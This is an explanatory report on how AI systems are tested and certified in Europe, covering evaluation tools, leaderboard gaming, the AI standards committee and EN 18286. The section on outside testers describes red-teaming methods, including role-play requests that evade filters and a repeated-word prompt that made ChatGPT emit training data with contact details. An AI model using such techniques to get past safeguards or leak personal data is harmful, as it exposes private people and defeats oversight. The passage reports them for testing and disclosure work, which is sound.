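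Governments and research institutes also offer software and facilities that people can use to run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Project Moonshot. Dioptra, which NIST released in July 2024, helps users measure how much particular attacks reduce a system's performance. OpenCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combines open software with public rankings. The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities provide physical and virtual test sites for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and smart cities.

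| Tool or facility | Who may use it | What it fixes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Anyone who can program | How the software queries models, handles errors and records results | Benchmark, settings and which runs to report |
| Moonshot | Anyone; it also has a web interface | Much the same, with tools for benchmarks and red teaming | Benchmark, settings and which runs to report |
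| Dioptra | Anyone with some technical skill | How users set up, record and repeat experiments with attacks | Choice of attacks and acceptable loss of performance |
| OpenCompass | Anyone, for the software; its operators run the official rankings | Prompts and scoring for many benchmarks | Whether the benchmarks suit the intended purpose |
| European facilities | Mainly companies in Europe, often for a fee | Site, equipment and expert help | Properties to test and pass marks |

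Inspect and Moonshot come with many public benchmarks, which makes a first test easy to run but gives no protection against contamination. Using the same tool does prevent some needless differences in scores. If two laboratories each write their own code to read a model's answers, one may accept "B" and the other only "(B)", and the same model will get two scores. With shared open software, any error in reading the answers would apply to both laboratories, and anyone could find it.

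The European facilities can test things that downloadable tools cannot, such as how well a farm robot works in mud. Such tests are harder for another laboratory to repeat exactly. None of these tools or facilities sets a pass mark, so readers learn little from a report that a provider "tested with Inspect" unless it also gives the benchmark, the settings and the pass mark.

### When several teams run the same test

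Teams that use the same software can still get different results. The government AI institutes began joint exercises in November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean teams led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented content and performance in several languages. In a later exercise led by Singapore, teams tested two models in ten languages and compared an AI grader's marks with human ones. The exercises, which were meant to improve testing methods rather than rank the models, showed that small differences in method could affect the scores.

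In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document that describes where such differences come from. Two companies may host the same model but allow different lengths of input, or one may use quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Teams may allow the model different amounts of reasoning before it answers, or leave its safeguards on in one test and off in another. A model's answers can also vary because the host processes requests in different batches.

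The Network advises teams to always use the same marking criteria and graders when they compare results. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their aim. To find out the most a model can do, they may need a different prompt for each model, because a prompt that works badly with one model will make it look less capable than it is. To find out how a product performs for customers, they should test it under the conditions in which customers use it. A conformity test usually has the second aim, so a standard should require the test to use the same settings as the product on sale.

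Before a full run, the Network advises evaluators to try a few items and compare the scores with published ones. A large gap may mean the host is running a degraded version of the model. Evaluators should keep the full record of questions and answers, the grader's record, the model version, host, settings and exact version of the test code. They should also label trial and final runs, so that nobody can pass off a lucky trial as the result.

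The Network recommends agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the report before evaluators receive the model, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. All this takes time and money, and the Network acknowledges that it doesn't yet know which steps a small evaluator should prioritize. A standard could at least make the records compulsory, because they take little effort to keep and nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

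### Leaderboards and private attempts

A leaderboard ranks systems by score, and Chatbot Arena became the best-known one for language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two systems' scores determines the chance that one beats the other. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead about 52%.

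Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers tested many unreleased variants and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories in that period.

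Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because each score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operator, Arena, pointed out that this difference is well within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each score. But a provider that can discard the lower score benefits from this luck. With margins of that size, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21.

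The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena's own simulation produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and Arena argues that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

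New votes reduce the bias in the long run, but slowly if the old votes still count. An 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after another 2,000. Arena planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if its provider had tested more than ten models in parallel.

A critique of the simulation, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that some variants really are better and that helping a provider find them is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair point if the provider then sells the variant that did best, but Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this. The best variant on the Arena may also just be the one that suits the Arena's voters. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit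 on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed requests, so the experiment doesn't show the same gain in human votes. The result still suggests that a model can get much better at one style of test without improving much elsewhere.

This matters more because providers don't receive equal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it. Arena accused them of undercounting open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The study's total is close to that, at 38.6%, with 29.7% for models with downloadable weights and 8.9% for fully open-source ones.

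Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models. They agree that private testing took place. Even with equal access, a provider with the money to build 27 variants would still have an advantage.

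Singh and colleagues recommend that the operator publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. They also want clear notice when the operator removes a model. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, while the official list of retired models had only 47.

A "provisional" label helps readers allow for luck, but it doesn't show how many attempts a provider made. If a standard accepts a leaderboard score as evidence, its rule on repeated attempts should also cover private variants, and it should require the provider to prove that the version on sale earned the score.

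## Involving users, civil society and outside testers

People who don't work for a provider can help write standards or test AI systems, and they often know things the provider doesn't. For example, a trade union may know how warehouse staff react to software that sets their pace, and a Polish speaker can tell whether a chatbot's Polish is rude. Writing a standard takes years of committee work, but a tester can find a serious flaw in an afternoon.

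### How Europe writes an AI standard

Experts can join JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI, only if a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, appoints them. National delegations represent their countries in plenary meetings, while working groups of experts write the drafts.

A project normally starts with a vote by the national members. The working group then drafts the text and seeks consensus, which means that no important party maintains a serious objection, even if not everybody agrees. During the public enquiry that follows, anyone can comment through a national body, and the members vote on the draft. The working group revises the text in response, and the members hold a Formal Vote on the final version. Under the general reforms in CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, the Formal Vote takes four weeks.

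At the enquiry, a draft needs both a majority of the members and a majority weighted by population, so a few large countries can stop a draft that most countries support.

Harmonised standards also have to satisfy the European Commission. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials followed the committee as non-voting observers. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission assesses each finished standard before citing it. After that, the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object.

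The main burden of taking part is time. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a four-day plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC listed a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026, a five-day meeting in London in early March and a three-day online plenary the following week. That makes 15 days of meetings in four months, not counting time spent reading drafts. A large company can send a different specialist to each meeting, but a charity with one person working on the subject has to choose which ones to attend.

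The EU helps fund four organisations' work on standards, not only on AI. Its average yearly grants are €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. According to the European Commission, the grants cover most of what the organisations spend, but they still struggle with long procedures and a shortage of people who understand standards.

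### Who sits on the committee

The best available figures on the committee's makeup come from a survey it ran in spring 2025. ETUC reported that 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and cautioned that the respondents may not be representative. The European Commission cites the survey as evidence that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the committee's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that industry dominates the committee and that the largest technology companies have too many seats.

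The survey can't settle this. If 74 of the 146 people who answered, just over half, came from the four non-industry groups, the non-industry share of the whole committee could be anywhere from 38%, if all 49 who didn't answer work for industry, to 63%, if none of them do. A consultant may also count as an independent expert while working for a technology company, so Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

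A headcount also gives the same weight to an expert who attends once a year as to the editor who writes the text. Judged by the roles they hold, the smaller organisations do better than one might expect. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

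The European Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who have built such systems, and that private companies are the main users of the resulting standards. If the committee adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers couldn't sit on it at all. This is a good argument against excluding providers, but it is weaker as a guide to how many seats they should have.

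The case for wider representation begins with the AI Act's use of harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights. Harmonised standards have a long history in product safety, but *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that nobody had used them for this purpose before. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, explains that the EU system was designed to leave political decisions to EU institutions and "purely technical" ones to standards bodies. An engineer can measure how often a hiring system rejects qualified older applicants, but deciding what rate is acceptable is a political matter.

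The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* adds that the Act's channels for consulting other groups aren't binding, which lets large corporations dominate. More seats for civil society would help, but they wouldn't give the committee a mandate to decide these questions, because civil society representatives are unelected too. The drafts mostly avoid the problem by leaving thresholds to providers, who have the most to gain from lenient ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that the Commission could instead write its own "common specifications", or that a public benchmarking institute could take up the questions the committee avoids.

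### The fast track of October 2025

Consensus among so many people is slow. The Commission's Joint Research Centre noted that even agreeing on new projects and their scope had often been difficult. By autumn 2025 the standards were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, intervened.

At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. The boards also allowed the committee to skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry went well. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026.

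Objections came within days. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported strong opposition from specialists on the committee, some of whom thought the decision broke the organisations' own rules. The leaders of several standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, lists trustworthiness, datasets and bias as the subjects of the accelerated drafts. These are among the subjects on which people outside industry have most to say.

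CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small companies, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. But people who answer an enquiry can only ask for changes, not edit the draft sentence by sentence as experts in a working group can. Comments on an approved draft are also held over until the next edition, so a country that likes most of a draft but has found a serious fault would have to vote against the whole draft to get the fault fixed sooner.

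The enquiry still gave national members real power, as its first test showed. The draft on quality management, which was not one of the six and was already heading to a vote, failed to reach either majority in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, ETUC reported. The experts revised it, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates its approval to June.

The fast track looks less successful at saving time. The new projects on accuracy and robustness, for instance, began only a few months before the target date. Perhaps the old procedure would have been even slower, but the experts gave up some control over the text to meet a deadline that most of the standards were likely to miss anyway.

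### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders can't easily judge such disputes because they can't see the discussions. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standards bodies, but said that privacy and copyright prevented public release of the minutes.

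Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the committee's minutes, the experts' affiliations and a better balance of interests. The complaint was against the Commission, since CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, her opening letter that September, Anjinho argued that the standards would involve broad choices about the right level of safety and rights protection, as well as technical choices.

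The legal dispute concerned the scope of a March 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The European Commission argued that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anjinho replied in April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court hadn't ruled on such documents.

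The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. However, she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that shapes how EU law works in practice, and suggested ways to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

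The outcome is weaker than the headline suggests, because the Ombudsman can't order the Commission to act and asked it only to encourage two private organisations. The commercial argument is fairly convincing for draft standards, since CEN and CENELEC's members sell the finished texts, but it's hard to see who would have paid for an agenda or a list of employers. The committee could publish how many experts each company and consultancy has sent without naming the experts, which would address much of the complaint with little effect on anyone's privacy.

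In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 standardisation regulation, as Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The proposals aim to speed up standards work and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Smaller companies have different interests from large ones, but they are still part of industry rather than civil society.

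### Four ways to use outside testers

Automated tests include only the questions their makers thought to ask. Outsiders ask other questions, and organisers have tried several ways to collect their findings.

The best-known public red-teaming event took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Over three days, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. Most were conference visitors who took part in a short session. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, reported in 2024 that asking a model to play a role often worked. Such a request looks like ordinary use, so a filter that searches for known attacks may let it through. The organisers gave the results to the companies whose models were tested, and later published a report and data for researchers.

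A red-teaming event can show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will meet it. Field tests address that question. NIST (2024) designed its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme with three levels: model testing, red teaming and field testing. One pilot task was to discuss television series without revealing the plot, as a harmless substitute for keeping a secret. Prepared questions can check whether an application normally manages this, red-teamers can try to trick it, and field testers can talk about the series as ordinary viewers would. A field tester might say that she is halfway through the third season and ask why a character seems sad, and the application might reveal the ending as part of a helpful answer.

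NIST created ARIA to improve assessment methods, not to certify products. NIST planned to publish results for every system tested, though developers could stay anonymous. ARIA tests only systems that their owners submit, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part. A standard that requires a field test would remove that choice.

In late 2024, Singapore's government brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and culture from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in four language models. More than 300 people also took part online. Participants tested the models in English and in their own languages. A translated American test would miss many of these stereotypes, because one about a particular region or religious group may have no American equivalent. Singapore published the findings in 2025 as a starting point for later tests.

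Users keep finding flaws after these events end. In 2023 a team of researchers, including several from Google DeepMind, found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, sometimes began to output its training data, including people's contact details. Earlier methods of extracting such data had made the model look much safer than it was. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before they published.

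They knew whom to contact, but many people who find a flaw don't, or fear that the provider will close their account for breaking its terms of use. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed three remedies: a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a trick that works on one model often works on other models and the products built on them. Software security has had comparable channels for decades. Of the four arrangements, a reporting channel is probably the easiest to write into a standard, because an assessor can send in a test report and see how the provider handles it.

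### From a volunteer's finding to a repeatable test

A report that a chatbot "gave me bad advice" is hard to use. Suppose a volunteer tells a city's housing benefit chatbot that her lodger has moved out, and it wrongly answers that she needn't report this.

The tester first asks the same question 20 times. If the chatbot answers wrongly seven times, the flaw is real, though its rate could be from about 15% to 59%. Next the tester changes one detail at a time, such as replacing the lodger with an adult son, having the lodger move in instead of out, or asking the question in Polish. If the errors appear whenever somebody leaves the household, whatever the language, the flaw is much wider than the volunteer's report suggested, and it has a definition that two people could apply in the same way.

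Benefits advisers who haven't seen the original conversation can now write 200 new questions about changes in a household and take the correct answers from the city's rules. Some questions should describe changes that nobody has to report, because otherwise a chatbot that told everyone to report everything would pass. The developers get half of the questions to work with, and the testers keep the rest for scoring.

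The result measures how well the chatbot handles one kind of question. It can't give an overall error rate, because the testers chose the subject after seeing the chatbot fail at it. It also can't rank chatbots fairly. If volunteers attacked only chatbot A and the testers ran the resulting questions on A and B, B would tend to look better, even if it had just as many flaws where nobody had looked.

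The number of reports is a poor measure of safety too, since twice as many volunteers will usually send in more of them. Two separate teams can give a rough idea of what remains. Suppose one team finds 30 distinct flaws, the other finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is

40 / 0.4 = 100

The teams found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 would remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. However, both teams will tend to find the easier flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the number remaining is probably at least 42.

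### Who volunteers

Volunteers who test AI systems at a hacker conference know more about computers than most users and are trying to make the system fail, so their success rate will usually be higher than the failure rate in ordinary use. Prizes can distort the results further. If each successful attack earns points, competitors have an incentive to repeat an easy attack rather than look for a hard one.

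The bias can also hide failures. Suppose the housing chatbot gives wrong answers to 12% of questions from people writing in a second language and 2% of those from everyone else. If second-language writers send 5% of the volunteers' questions but 30% of the users' questions, the two error rates are:

volunteers: 0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.5%

users: 0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 2% = 5.0%

The volunteers' result makes the chatbot look twice as good as it is. If the organisers asked about language, they can correct for this by weighting each group's results by its share of real users. But with only a few second-language volunteers, the corrected figure will be very uncertain, so it would be better to recruit more and pay them for their time. Organisers can't correct for differences they didn't record, such as patience or trust in machines. If a group such as blind users had no volunteers, they also have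 no results to weight for that group.

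## Assessing conformity: self-assessment, audits and certificates

A volunteer who finds a flaw in a city's housing chatbot has shown that it gets one kind of question wrong. The city also wants to know whether the provider meets the whole standard, which requires someone to check the evidence clause by clause. The provider, a customer or an independent body can do this.

### Who checks

A provider that checks itself (first-party assessment) knows the system well and can do the work cheaply, but it also wants to sell the system. A customer that audits a supplier (second-party assessment) has better motives and can concentrate on its own use of the product. But few customers have the staff or bargaining power to do this, and a supplier with 200 customers can't host 200 audits a year. In a third-party audit, an independent body does the work once and issues a certificate that every customer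 can read.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management for AI, counts an audit as internal even if an outside firm carries it out on the organisation's behalf. A provider that hires consultants to review its paperwork is therefore still assessing itself. Providers also pay certification bodies, but those bodies make their own decisions and work under rules the provider can't change.

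A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or DAkkS in Germany, enforces those rules. Its assessors review the certification body's procedures, check the auditors' qualifications and watch some audits. They work from international standards, including ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. Accreditation covers particular subjects, so a body accredited for ISO 9001 may not be accredited for AI. Companies can issue certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look up the issuer before relying on one.

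Under EU product law, organisations called notified bodies assess certain products before sale. A national authority designates each body and notifies the European Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, provides for a single application from bodies that want to assess both AI and, for example, medical devices.

### What an auditor examines

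An audit of a management system usually starts with the organization's documents. If they look adequate, the auditors visit to check whether staff follow them. The auditors return for shorter visits each year and repeat the full audit every three years.

Suppose an auditor visits the maker of software that sorts job applications. She picks an update from May and asks for the test plan, the results and the name of the person who approved the release. Then she asks that person what would have happened if the test had failed. If nobody can find the test results, she records a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. The company has to correct any serious nonconformity before it can get the certificate.

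Auditors look at samples, so they miss some problems. If a company released 400 updates and skipped the tests for 20 of them, an auditor who picks 20 updates at random has about a 35% chance of picking none of the untested ones. She can improve her odds of finding one by choosing updates released just before a deadline.

An auditor who checks procedures will probably not run the software. A notified body that assesses a product under the AI Act can demand more evidence or more tests, and must test the system itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, according to Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a webinar from the certification company BSI. This assessment checks performance much better than an audit of procedures does, but most high-risk systems will not have to go through it.

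### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286:2026 is the finished version of the European draft on quality management, and the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. This description follows the October 2025 draft. The committee revised that draft after national members voted it down in January 2026, and some later clauses are numbered differently in the BSI slides, so anyone preparing for an audit needs the published edition.

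The European draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. A product could therefore fully meet the draft's definition even if its customers were dissatisfied.

The provider has to start with a compliance strategy. For each of the AI Act's essential requirements, such as human oversight or accuracy, it can use a harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, another standard or its own solution. In the draft's example of the last option, a maker of fall detectors develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment. A provider that takes this route must document objective evidence that the method meets the legal requirement.

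It then has to turn the law into requirements for each system that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. "Complete" presumably means that the requirements cover every applicable legal duty.

The provider must also test each system, control its suppliers and review the effects of changes. It stays responsible for any work it outsources. After release, it must monitor each system until nobody uses it, and if one system has a fault, it must check whether its other systems have the same fault. Once it finds a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or a reasonably plausible one, it must report to the authorities immediately. The deadline is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for any other serious incident.

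The draft has weaker requirements for involving the people whom the system affects. One example describes consulting workers and their representatives about a system for recruiting or managing staff as "essential". But the provision it illustrates is only that the provider "should consider" consultation, so a provider that considered it and decided against it would still conform. A channel for employees to report concerns is also optional.

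### How the annex maps clauses to the law

Annex ZA of a harmonised standard lists the legal provisions that each clause supports. It may be the most important page for a lawyer, because the presumption of conformity covers only the provisions it lists. The October 2025 draft had the following entries.

| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Clauses in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1), first sentence | Having a quality management system | 4.1 to 4.4, 5.1, 5.3 |
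| 17(1)(a) | Compliance strategy, including changes | 4.4, 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 |
| 17(1)(b) | Design | 8.3 |
| 17(1)(c) and (d) | Quality control; testing and validation | 8.4 |
| 17(1)(e) | Standards and other specifications used | 4.4 |
| 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1, if the risk management system complies with Article 9 |
| 17(1)(h) and Article 72 | Monitoring after release | 9.4 |
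| 17(1)(i) | Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
| 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| 17(1)(l) | Resources and supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| 17(1)(m) | Who is accountable for what | 5.3 |
| 17(2) | Proportion to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Writing the technical documentation before sale and keeping it current | 8.7.1 |

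The entry for Article 11 covers only part of the relevant paragraph of the Act. The rest of that paragraph requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance and refers to a long list of contents. The standard therefore supports a presumption that the provider has and maintains a file, but not that the file contains what the Act requires.

The larger omissions are the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, which cover risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider that follows EN 18286 needs procedures for meeting these requirements but is not presumed to have met them. Under the entry for risk management, for example, clause 8.1 counts only if the provider's risk management system satisfies Article 9 by some other means.

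The draft also has no normative references, so a provider can conform without applying any other standard. It states that a provider "can" use prEN 18228, the draft on risk management, in whole or in part.

### From draft to presumption

The draft went out for public enquiry in October 2025 under the ordinary procedure, not the disputed fast track. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The BSI slides still described it as unpublished on 21 July, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* later confirmed publication.

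The presumption of conformity could not apply until the harmonised standard was cited in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, that happened on 14 October 2026, when the journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. European Parliament Research also dates the standard to October.

Companies that rely on cited standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding law. Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a law firm's briefing, adds the usual qualification that the presumption holds unless there is evidence of nonconformity. The Commission was therefore a little too generous when it described these companies as automatically deemed compliant, in a reply summarised by the European Ombudsman. In practice, an authority that doubts the quality system of a provider following EN 18286 has to find a fault in it,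 whereas a provider that designed its own system has to show why it is good enough.

Suppose the maker of the job application software says it follows the standard, and an authority investigates. If the authority finds that staff never ran the tests described in the procedures, the presumption does not protect the company, because the company did not follow the standard. The presumption also does not apply if the authority finds that the software rejects older applicants unfairly, because it covers the quality system and not the software's decisions.

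The presumption of conformity depends on whether the provider meets the relevant clauses, so it does not require a certificate. A certificate is only evidence that the provider met those clauses at the time of the audit. The presumption lasts only as long as the standard's reference stays in the Official Journal's list, so a provider has to keep checking that list.

### The dates, the missing standards and the legal routes

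CEN-CENELEC announced that EN 18286 "changes everything", but for more than a year after its citation most of the duties it supports will not apply. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and European Parliament Research give the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
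- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

Most of the standards are still unpublished. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards* lists 18 published documents from the European committee and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. Those still in draft in October 2026 included risk management (prEN 18228), bias (prEN 18283), datasets (prEN 18284), cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and the whole prEN 18229 series, from logging to robustness. A provider can already get a presumption of conformity for how it organises its work, but not for any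 requirement on how the system behaves.

Under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the requirements for the system. If those are still missing in December 2027, these providers will have to use a notified body.

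AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law. The European Parliament and Council clarified that such a product doesn't automatically need a notified body. If its own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so. BSI wrongly states, on a slide advertising its testing service, that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system "will be required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment".

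Notified bodies may also be scarce. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, those already working under product laws can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI without a separate designation under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for regulated products begin. The bodies can apply for designation at any time, but a medical device company planning a launch for autumn 2028 would be wise to ask whether its usual notified body has done so.

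The amending regulation also extends a simplified form of quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. This reduces their paperwork, but a small company's hiring software can reject as many people as a large company's.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and organisations were obtaining certificates for it well before EN 18286 existed. The two standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff competence and documents, but differ in what a certificate covers.

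| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| What the auditor wants to know | Does the organisation govern AI responsibly? | Does the quality system keep each AI system compliant with the AI Act? |
| Controls | The organisation selects them from an annex and justifies what it leaves out | The standard sets requirements for each system |
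| Reporting serious incidents to authorities | No specific requirement | Deadlines of two, ten and 15 days |
| Presumption of conformity | None | Article 17 and a few related provisions |

Naderi and colleagues consider a mature ISO/IEC 42001 system a good base for EN 18286. Most of the extra work would be in design, testing, technical documentation and incident reporting. They are less keen on using EN 18286 for systems that aren't high-risk. By their count, auditors could apply about 47% of it unchanged and another 37% with some reinterpretation, but the remaining 16% would have nothing to refer to. Since the standard defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, a certificate could mean almost nothing for a company with few such requirements. They deserve credit for pointing this out, since BSI sells certification.

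ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, mainly on what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit needs. Without such rules, a certification body could win customers by offering cheaper, shorter audits by less qualified staff. An accreditation body can use the standard to refuse or withdraw the accreditation of a certification body that does this. ISO/IEC 42006 improves audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but even a competent auditor can't fail an organisation for missing a performance level that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't contain.

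### A certified provider with a bad system

EN 18286 has the same limitation, although it covers testing in much more detail. Clause 8.4.1 of the draft requires test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but the provider sets those limits.

Suppose the company that makes the job application software tests it on 1,000 applications from people whom experienced recruiters considered well qualified. The company's test plan allows up to 450 rejections, and the software rejects 400. The auditor finds a written plan, a limit dated before the test, conditions another team could reproduce and a signed report showing that the software passed. The company has met the clause, although its software rejected 40% of the well-qualified applicants in the test.

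A good auditor would object, because the draft also requires test plans to suit the intended purpose and align with best practices. She could argue that no sensible employer would accept a limit of 45%. But the standard contains no figure she could cite, and another auditor might accept the company's reasons. Even if the company has a certificate, a regulator could still find the software insufficiently accurate under Article 15 of the AI Act.

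Certification bodies could make this much harder to hide by attaching a page to each certificate that lists the name and version of every system covered, the limits the provider chose and the latest results. An employer could understand a result such as "450 of 1,000" without an auditor's help. Providers would probably resist, and the drafts don't require such a page.

### What certificates predict

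ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have followed certified organisations long enough to see whether their AI systems do less harm. The record of older management-system standards is longer and moderately encouraging.

David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies in a 2010 study of ISO 9001. Companies that adopted the standard were more likely to survive than similar ones that didn't, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They were also somewhat more likely to report no injuries, but the researchers found no clear change in the total cost of injuries. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, and these results suggest that a certificate can go with better management without much effect on a harm the standard doesn't directly address. Matching similar companies can't rule out that better-run ones were more inclined to seek certification.

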